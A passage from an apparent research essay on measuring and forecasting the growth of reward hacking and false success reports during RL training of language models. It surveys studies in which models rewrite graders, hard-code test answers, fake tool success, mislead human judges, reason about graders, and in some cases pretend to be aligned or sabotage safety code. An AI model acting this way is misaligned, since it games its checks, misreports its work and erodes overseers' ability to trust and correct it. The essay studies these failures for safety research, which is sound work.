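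The reward curve is a poor substitute for such checkpoints. Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of their longest run from the first half, and they estimate a margin of error of about 0.02 in the final pass rate. If the coding assistant went from almost never making false reports to making them after every failure, its average reward would rise by at most 0.02, so the change could happen without a visible departure from the predicted curve.

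## How to forecast and measure growth during a run

False reports can spread without showing up in the reward curve, even when they earn far more than an extra 0.02. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, even a complete record of training can't show whether the evaluator is accepting wrong answers. Measuring the growth of false reports therefore requires information from outside the evaluator, and often many more samples than an ordinary evaluation collects.

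### Why the training record isn't enough

The proof compares two imaginary worlds with the same automatic test. Every answer the test accepts is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. A developer trains the same starting model in both worlds, using the same random choices. The model gives the same first answer in each world, the test returns the same verdict, and the model changes in the same way. The second answers therefore match too, as does the rest of the training run.

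A monitor that uses only this record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first world or misses the wrong answers in the second. A monitor that decides partly at random does no better, because its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient.

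Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. If we label each accepted answer correct or wrong and then reverse every label, both sets of labels fit the record equally well. A monitor's guess about a given answer is right under one set and wrong under the other, so under at least one set the monitor has at least a 50% chance of being wrong.

The proof doesn't apply to a monitor with outside knowledge of the task. Someone who reads a program and knows what it should do can often see that it is wrong, whatever the test result. The log-reading agent that Wang and colleagues tested could draw on this kind of knowledge. A reward curve gives an observer no code or reports to check. It can rise in the same way whether the model is writing better code or more convincing false reports, and a longer curve from the same evaluator doesn't show which is happening.

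### A measurement procedure

A developer can measure the growth of misleading behavior in six steps:

1. Write down a definition of the behavior before training and keep it fixed.
2. Find out what is true with a check that the reward doesn't use.
3. Sample the starting model, with separate counts for hard and easy tasks.
4. Test the model on the same prompts at regular checkpoints.
5. Train a control model with the loophole closed.
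6. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.

The definition of a hack can change the measured rate considerably. *Steering RL Training*, the benchmark described earlier in which a model could replace the function that graded its code, counts a response as a hack only if the code fails the real tests and passes the model's own. By this definition, the trained models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also wrote their own grading function. A developer who began counting those cases halfway through a run would see the hacking rate rise by 14 percentage points with no change in the model.

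Deng and colleagues use a broader definition of a hack for the same loophole. They also count a correct solution as a hack if the model's grading function is harmful, meaning that it accepts a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is weaker than the real tests. A program can apply these rules to millions of responses without anyone judging what the model intended.

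For the coding assistant, the independent check could run the real tests on a copy of the code that the model can't alter, then compare the results with the model's report. The check should stay out of the reward, because otherwise training could favor false reports that the check misses. The test prompts should also vary in superficial ways. *Steering RL Training* used one name for the grading function during training but chose from ten similar names during evaluation, to make sure the model hadn't just memorized the original.

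The developer should measure the reward bias as well as the frequency. Estimating a gap of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 false reports. If the assistant makes false reports in 0.1% of its attempts at hard tasks, collecting that many would take about 2.5 million attempts, more than most developers could run. The developer could instead rewrite honest reports of failure as false ones and submit both versions to the evaluator. This takes fewer attempts, but the result is useful only if the rewritten reports resemble those the model would write.

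### Measuring the starting rate

If 3,000 independent samples contain no false reports, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% rate would produce none in 3,000 attempts only about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 samples with no false reports. Hard and easy tasks each need this many samples, since a combined sample made up mostly of easy tasks could miss a problem that occurs only on hard ones.

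An average rate can also be low even when the behavior is common on a few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a given behavior, for example by sampling many responses to it. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

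Forecasts based on 900 prompts predicted the risk of a model giving out dangerous chemical or biological information across 90,000 prompts, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a training run, a similar forecast could indicate whether the full set of tasks is likely to include some on which the starting model often makes false reports. But the method applies to a fixed model, so it can't predict how the rate of false reports will change during training.

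### How many samples each checkpoint needs

Detecting a change takes more samples than putting a limit on a rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of test questions needed to compare two models. With one response to each prompt and no correlation between the two sets of results, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

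where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula is only approximate when the expected counts are very small.

| Starting rate | Rate at checkpoint | Samples needed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.126% | 262,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,060 |

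The first row shows the rise calculated earlier under the plain gradient for a run as long as R1-Zero's. Detecting it would take about 262,000 attempts at hard tasks from the starting model and the same number from the final model.

Using tasks that resemble one another can raise these numbers further. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for the similarity between questions. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so a similar effect among coding tasks from the same software projects would raise it from 23,500 to more than 200,000.

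Testing many checkpoints also creates more chances for a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can adjust for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter significance threshold for more comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.25% instead of 5%, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at that threshold takes about 45,000 samples per checkpoint.

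Using the same tasks at each checkpoint reduces noise, but the effect may be small for a rare behavior. If all the false reports come from 1% of tasks, and their rate on those tasks doubles from 10% to 20% between two checkpoints, reusing the tasks lowers the required number of samples per checkpoint from 23,500 to about 20,400.

Reading the model's probabilities directly can reduce the number of tasks needed much further. A developer could cut off transcripts in which the tests have failed just before the model states the result, then record the probability it assigns to claiming success. This removes the randomness of sampling, so about 780 tasks would be enough in the same example. But the method covers only the wordings the developer checks. Jones and colleagues use a similar shortcut and note that the probability of one specific output may not reflect how often the model gives harmful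 instructions in general.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, is a bad way to reduce noise. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so a false report with a probability of 0.1% would almost never appear. The measured rate could stay near zero until false reports became the most likely response, and then jump.

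### Why a slow rise can go unnoticed

Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts. On 1,000 hard tasks, the coding assistant would make about one false report at the start and two after its rate had doubled. A test for statistical significance would detect this increase less than 10% of the time.

Under the plain gradient with η set to 1, that doubling takes about 25,000 steps, roughly half the number false reports need to reach 50%. An evaluation that can't detect false reports until they reach 1% would first detect them after about 45,200 steps, only about 5,400 steps before they reach 50%. It would therefore show almost nothing during the long period in which the developer could most easily intervene.

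OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a harmless habit spread in a similar way, as the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit didn't show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time. The company looked for the cause only after a later model used such words even more.

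The habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention them. An evaluation that left out the Nerdy personality would have missed most of the mentions.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing training responses that contained the creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The company also tracked how often the words appeared during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

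This is good evidence that rewarding a minor feature in one setting can spread it to others. It is weaker evidence about how small a bias can be and still accumulate, because OpenAI describes the rewards as particularly high and doesn't report the size of the reward gap. Later training on the models' own responses may also have reinforced the habit, so the increase didn't necessarily come from one long reinforcement learning run.

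### Checkpoints, controls and repeated runs

Testing at regular checkpoints matters partly because growth isn't always steady. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that could earn reward by rewriting tests. The model first tried to hack and failed, then went back to solving the tasks legitimately, and later hacked successfully. A developer who stopped testing during the second phase could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

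A control run uses the same starting model, tasks and settings but removes the reward for the behavior. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time when they later encountered it, compared with 79% for models trained with it open. Ordinary coding practice or a misunderstanding of the instructions therefore probably did not cause the hacking.

The control run for the coding assistant should give false reports the same average reward as honest accounts of failure. If false reports still increased, the extra reward in the original run couldn't fully explain the increase there. Giving false reports zero reward instead would discourage them, so comparing the two runs would exaggerate the effect of the original 0.02 gap.

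A single pair of runs can still mislead, because chance affects whether and when an exploit takes hold. If an exploit takes hold in one run out of five, three runs have about a 51% chance of missing it. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Few developers could afford to repeat a large run that often, which is a reason to look for ways to forecast the outcome from smaller runs.

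### Forecasting onset with SimHack

Deng and colleagues developed SimHack, a simulator that predicts before a run starts when reward hacking will become common. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. To build and test the simulator, they recorded 325 GRPO runs covering 33 training recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. The recipes differed in model size, task order, number of attempts per task, learning rate and other settings.

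The models were Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming problems with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the model could replace the grading function, as in *Steering RL Training*. In the others, passing the examples shown in the prompt was enough for full reward, so the model could hard-code their answers. Exploiting either loophole is reward hacking of an automatic test and need not involve deceiving anyone.

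For each task, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, instead of simulating the language model itself. At each step, it selects the tasks the recipe specifies and samples responses from these probabilities. It gives each response an advantage based on the rest of its group, as GRPO does, and uses the results to update the probabilities for every task, including those outside the batch.

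The updates act on log-odds. Let u be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of a hack on a particular task, measured relative to the "anything else" category. Apart from a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

u_new = u + η(Au + b).

Here η is the learning rate relative to the one in the runs used to fit the simulator, and A and b depend on the responses in the batch. The term b can change a task's log-odds even if training hasn't affected that task before, while Au strengthens or weakens the change so far. The researchers fit the parameters behind A and b to the behavior recorded at each step of a few real runs.

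This design includes two effects discussed earlier. A hack can directly promote more hacking only after the model samples it, and correct responses to one task can make hacks more likely on another. The second effect is much like the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model, and ran each recipe ten times to check. SimHack's predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of the other five. SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

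The averages make both methods look slightly more accurate than they were, because they include one recipe, with a lower learning rate, that had an error of exactly zero under both. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

The large error from real runs shows how much chance affects when hacking begins. The error was 44.5% for one recipe, which left the most frequently hacked tasks until last. A developer who ran that recipe a few times could get a poor estimate of the typical starting point.

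Prediction also takes less compute than repeating the full run. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while each run of the larger model took about 49. But SimHack also needs the starting probabilities for each task. To estimate them, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses. That is roughly as many as 20 average runs of the larger model would generate at the standard batch size. The same samples can be reused for many recipes with the same starting model, so the method is most useful for comparing many recipes.

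### What changed the onset

The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset, since the same starting model reached 50% hacking at very different times under different recipes. The kind of hack also mattered. When models could pass by satisfying only the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to satisfy them were fairly common at first. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer then, but eventually dominated.

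More attempts per task could make hacking start earlier. The researchers compared 16, 32 and 64 attempts per task and suggest that larger groups of attempts are more likely to contain a rare hack that training can reinforce. Larger groups also meant more responses per training step, so starting at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean that hacking started after fewer responses.

The learning rate also had an effect. The recipe that probably never reached onset used a learning rate less than half the standard one. A lower rate also slows useful learning, so a later onset doesn't by itself mean the model will have learned more by the time hacking takes over.

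Training on easy tasks first led to earlier hacking than many other task orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard tasks then come later, when fewer correct responses compete with a hack the model has already found. They used SimHack to choose four other orders and then tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began.

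These forecasts require reference runs in which the behavior grows. In the SimHack experiments, a successful hack raised the reward by 3 points, and the average run lasted only about 230 steps. False reports that earn an extra 0.02 might not increase measurably in a run that short, leaving the simulator almost nothing to learn from. A developer could raise the extra reward for false reports in the reference runs and then simulate the smaller one, but Deng and colleagues didn't test whether predictions stay accurate when the size of the reward changes.

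## Whether what grows is a disposition to deceive

Even an exact count of the coding assistant's false reports would not explain why it makes them. As Turner pointed out, a reward need not strengthen any attempt to deceive. Several mechanisms inside the model could lead it to write "all tests passed" after a failure, and its behavior on other tasks and under other evaluators would depend on which one was responsible.

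### What a rewarded false report could strengthen

| What the update strengthens | On new tasks | When the evaluator changes |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase, such as "all tests passed" | The phrase appears at the end of other coding tasks but rarely elsewhere | The phrase persists until new rewards discourage it |
| A confident tone | The model sounds sure of itself on any subject, whether it is right or wrong | The tone persists at first, even if the new evaluator prefers caution |
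| Approval-seeking | The model tells people what they seem to want to hear | The model adapts to the new evaluator's tastes and admits failure if candor seems welcome |
| Attention to grading | The model misleads where checks look weak and is honest where they look strong | False statements move to whatever the new evaluator seems likely to miss |
| Planning to deceive | The model keeps a false story consistent and removes evidence against it | The model may stay honest until it expects nobody to check |

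One update can strengthen several of these tendencies, because it changes every parameter that affected the response. Attention to grading and planning to deceive are the hardest to tell apart, since both lead the model to adapt to the evaluator. But a model that only attends to its grade would gain nothing by misleading anyone when it believes nobody is grading it.

A developer could begin to separate these explanations without further training by telling the finished model that a program will compare its report with the real test results. If the model is repeating a habitual phrase, it should still do so after this warning, whereas a model that attends to grading should report the failure honestly.

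The reward also affects which explanation is more likely. Suppose 90% of the coding assistant's false reports come from habit, and the evaluator accepts 30% of them. The rest come from reasoning about what the evaluator will check, and it accepts 50% of those. The overall acceptance rate is still 32%, and honest accounts of failure still earn 0.30. The habitual reports then earn no more than honest ones, while the calculated reports earn 0.20 more, which accounts for the entire average gap of 0.02. If the evaluator accepted 32% of both kinds, the reward would not favor calculation over habit, and habit would probably gain more because it is more common.

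Cotra's argument therefore depends on whether reasoning about the evaluator earns more reward than simpler habits do. The answer could depend on whether a stock phrase is enough to fool the evaluator or whether it takes a well-planned story.

### Training that made people worse judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that training can make a model better at misleading people, not just automatic graders. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two models with about seven billion parameters each, which are small by current standards.

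Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model, which was trained in one version on people's judgments of similar arguments and in another on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. The other model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

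The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. Correct judgments earned a bonus. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong responses that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
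| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues had removed careless judges during a practice stage, so less carefully selected people might have done worse.

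This is direct evidence that the false-positive rate can rise during training, which makes deception harder to discourage. Suppose people like these judges assigned the reward, honest attempts succeeded 30% of the time, and a caught deception was penalized 1 point. By the earlier break-even formula, the rise in the false-positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2% would increase the required audit rate from about 11% to 24%.

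The researchers tested whether the imperfect reward was responsible by training the models again with rewards for correct answers only. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong responses increased much less. This points to the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, as the cause. For the passages, though, this reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing, and judges more often said they were unsure. Some of the difference may therefore come from weaker arguments rather than greater honesty.

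The experiment shows that people ended up with false beliefs, but not that the models intended this. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended" because the developers didn't intend it. Little intent may be needed to mislead people. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which are the kind people write.

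The programs also became harder to read, which made errors harder to find. But the reward came from an automatic test, so code couldn't have earned more of it by misleading people. The code may have become harder to read as a side effect of learning to pass a few tests.

The passages are more compatible with a computation about persuasion. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its reward model could reward both. But a habit of writing persuasive prose would be enough to explain the results.

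Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on the model trained with RLHF. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger. This result fits the idea that the RLHF model had no deceptive plan, but it is weak evidence because the model could have represented such a plan in a way the probe didn't detect.

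More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another kind of evidence. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Afterward, the model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It explicitly planned to exploit a test, though the target was a program and not a person.

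### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

If training strengthens the reasoning behind a rewarded answer, rewarding only honest answers might still teach a model to cheat. In 2025, researchers mentored by Turner tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model simple programming problems and showed it the tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack.

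The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses to each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with an AI judge and by hand. After removing the instruction that encouraged hacking, they fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 responses, including the reasoning.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had learned from was honest. Leaving the instruction in place during fine-tuning reduced hacking.

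The model's reasoning in the training responses offers a likely explanation. Half of the responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty tests but then wrote the correct program. Most responses were less suspicious. When a reader asked for ten at random, one of the researchers judged two clearly suspicious and one borderline.

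The same training data also raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o. It lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than when the instruction was left in. The effect therefore didn't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text.

Readers raised several objections in the public comments:

- The result may be unsurprising, because fine-tuning a model on responses to a prompt, with the prompt removed, is a known way to make it act as if the prompt were still there. The researchers agreed that their method was related, but were surprised that the effect outweighed entirely honest answers.
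- The AI judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers had found two or three such cases by hand and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- The researchers reported that their method caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary fine-tuning on nothing but hacks. One reader called this comparison misleading, because the ordinary fine-tuning kept the instruction and so could teach the model to hack only when told to.
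- Nobody had fine-tuned the model on the answers alone. Without that test, it isn't certain that the reasoning caused the increase, and one of the researchers agreed that it would be valuable.

Another reader pointed out that training on a line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write that reasoning again, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that originally produced it. The gradient favors whichever change most easily makes those words more likely.

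Written reasoning can also differ from the process that produces an answer. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compares coding runs with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the models more often wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hacked the tests. The researchers compared only a few runs, so they don't claim that the penalty was the cause. A reader later removed the reasoning entirely from one of the models, and it still hacked in all 20 samples.

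The perfect-labels experiment still supports Turner's broader point that how a model reaches a rewarded answer matters as well as the answer. But it also makes that point less reassuring, because if a model can be rewarded for a misleading answer without becoming more deceptive, rewarding an honest answer can also strengthen thoughts about cheating. Suppose the coding assistant wonders whether the evaluator will check the test log, decides that it will, and reports a failure honestly. Rewarding that report could make the model more likely to consider the same question next time, when it might decide that the evaluator won't check.

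The result doesn't carry over directly to a long reinforcement learning run. Fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the chosen responses, whereas GRPO raises the probability of thoughts about the evaluator only if responses containing them tend to score above average. Ordinary reinforcement learning also doesn't remove an instruction between sampling and training. The researchers thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why the leading models of the time hacked.

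### Reasoning about the grader

Some evidence suggests that attention to grading grows during a large reinforcement learning run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a part of OpenAI o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as when a model playing an office assistant considers how the scenario awards points.

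OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during training in tests of ability, tests of alignment and games. Successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same period, so frequent rewards for cheating probably did not cause the increase. Working out how a task is graded can help a model do the task properly, for instance by revealing which details matter. Schoen and Nitishinskaya regard metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself, but that a model would need to get around oversight.

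A related experiment suggests that the change affected decisions as well as words. Schoen describes a small test environment in which hints about the reward conflict with a direct instruction, and the model increasingly favored the hints as training continued. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noted that the released o3 scored lower than the training checkpoints and suggested that later safety training was why. If so, the checkpoints would be better evidence than the final model of what reinforcement learning had strengthened.

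The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts contain metagaming. Even if they do, paying attention to grading is not the same as planning to deceive. One comment in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes a model that often justified a bad action by finding a way to conclude that the developers had wanted it. A model that reasons this way may do something harmful without seeing itself as deceiving anyone.

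### Whether learned exploits spread to other tasks

If training strengthens only a specific trick, that trick should be of little use on a different task or test. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models that had learned to cheat in their arithmetic game ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem. An AI monitor then looked for cheating among the solutions that passed.

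The rate of cheating rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after training on the game, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was still only 3% after the contaminated fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

In the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always rewritten the test. On HumanEval, the models wrote programs that returned the expected answers for the visible tests. One model had to find the largest number that divides another evenly, and its program returned 1 because that satisfied both tests the model could see. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a single technique.

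The evidence supports a moderate version of this conclusion. The models used a kind of cheating that the game hadn't taught them, and penalties in the game reduced it. But the new problems used the same two-file format, and the prompt again said that only passing the test would count. The monitor checked only for hard-coded answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models had stopped trying to rewrite tests. The models may also have carried a habit of making the test pass into similar-looking tasks without having any broader interest in reward.

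Another result from the same researchers suggests that what grows may be narrower than a disposition to deceive. In their inoculation-prompting runs, the models used the exploit almost every time during training, but almost never after the instruction to use it was removed. The models had learned from the reward to cheat in response to that instruction.

The effect of training on exploits also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. After fine-tuning, Qwen models used the unfamiliar exploits more often only when the prompt asked them to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so even without being asked.

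Yudelson and Ivanov tested transfer with a much wider range of exploits. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI, on varied coding tasks without telling them about the exploits. Many of these exploits required attention to the particular task, but GPT-OSS found ways to avoid this. In one environment with well-protected tests, it replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success.

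Both models then attempted more exploits in unfamiliar environments, but the increase was uneven. Their exploits worked well where the task resembled training or the scoring was obvious. Elsewhere, they often stopped after trying one idea. In a maze task, they usually didn't look for the file that calculated the score, but the few times they did, they found it and exploited it.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and a mild tendency to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced more uniform gains wherever a reward was available. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model could have such a drive and still be bad at exploring unfamiliar environments. The slight length penalty they used may also have discouraged long searches.

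### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

The strongest evidence for a broader change comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). "Emergent misalignment" means that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior in unrelated situations. As Golechha and colleagues describe the experiment, Anthropic either told its models about several ways to cheat on coding tests or used synthetic documents to teach the models these exploits. It then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked.

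The models learned to cheat and also became misaligned on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that the models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Pretending to be aligned is much closer to a disposition to deceive than hard-coding a test answer is. According to Golechha and colleagues, the synthetic documents alone did not make Anthropic's models more misaligned, which suggests that learning to cheat did.

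The meaning of the exploit apparently affected the result. Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that reduced the wider misalignment: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation for the last is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like an AI that breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission learns to follow an unusual instruction. The reward can be the same in both cases, so this fits Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what training strengthens.

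Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the findings with four open models. The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits. When they knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on a test for this behavior, but showed misalignment in no more than 5.5% of trials on three other tests. In a second run with a different random seed, it framed the colleague in 39% of trials. Some of this misalignment may not have come from cheating, because a control model trained without working exploits also drifted slightly toward misalignment. The larger Olmo model showed a clearer increase over its control.

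The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of two models, including the larger Olmo, before any reinforcement learning. Reading about reward hacking may therefore have taught these models to associate it with other bad behavior, which would make it harder to attribute the later results to reward.

The effect of framing did not clearly replicate either. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, some allowing cheating and others forbidding it. The model learned to cheat under all of them, fastest when asked to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, rates were highest with prompts that allowed or requested cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. Each prompt had only one run, so chance could explain this.

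Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in either of their models. Scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero, except on one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed before training. To try to induce wider misalignment, they also took a model that had already learned to cheat and told it that cheating was a sign of a broken and unsafe AI. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the model became no more misaligned on the other tests. It never mentioned the warning in the transcripts they read.

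Both models were capable of emergent misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. The difference may come from the training method. Fine-tuning a model on examples it didn't write can give it a new character, while on-policy training tends to keep it near its starting point. One commenter claimed to know of several private attempts to produce wider misalignment by rewarding hacks, all of which had failed and gone unpublished. If that is right, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

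Anthropic's result and the weaker replications may both be correct for the models tested. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models, or models with a stronger sense of their own character, may be more likely to conclude from their cheating that they are bad. They also note that their environments contained only three exploits, which a model could memorize without learning anything general. Yudelson and Ivanov used many more exploits and found less misalignment, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce it.

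These experiments don't show what a gap as small as 0.02 would strengthen in the coding assistant, or whether a model that learns to fool an automatic test will also lie to a person. Yudelson and Ivanov consider their result almost no evidence against the possibility that reward hacking could lead to misalignment in the future. Their models often failed to look for a second exploit after the first one didn't work, and a more capable model might keep looking.
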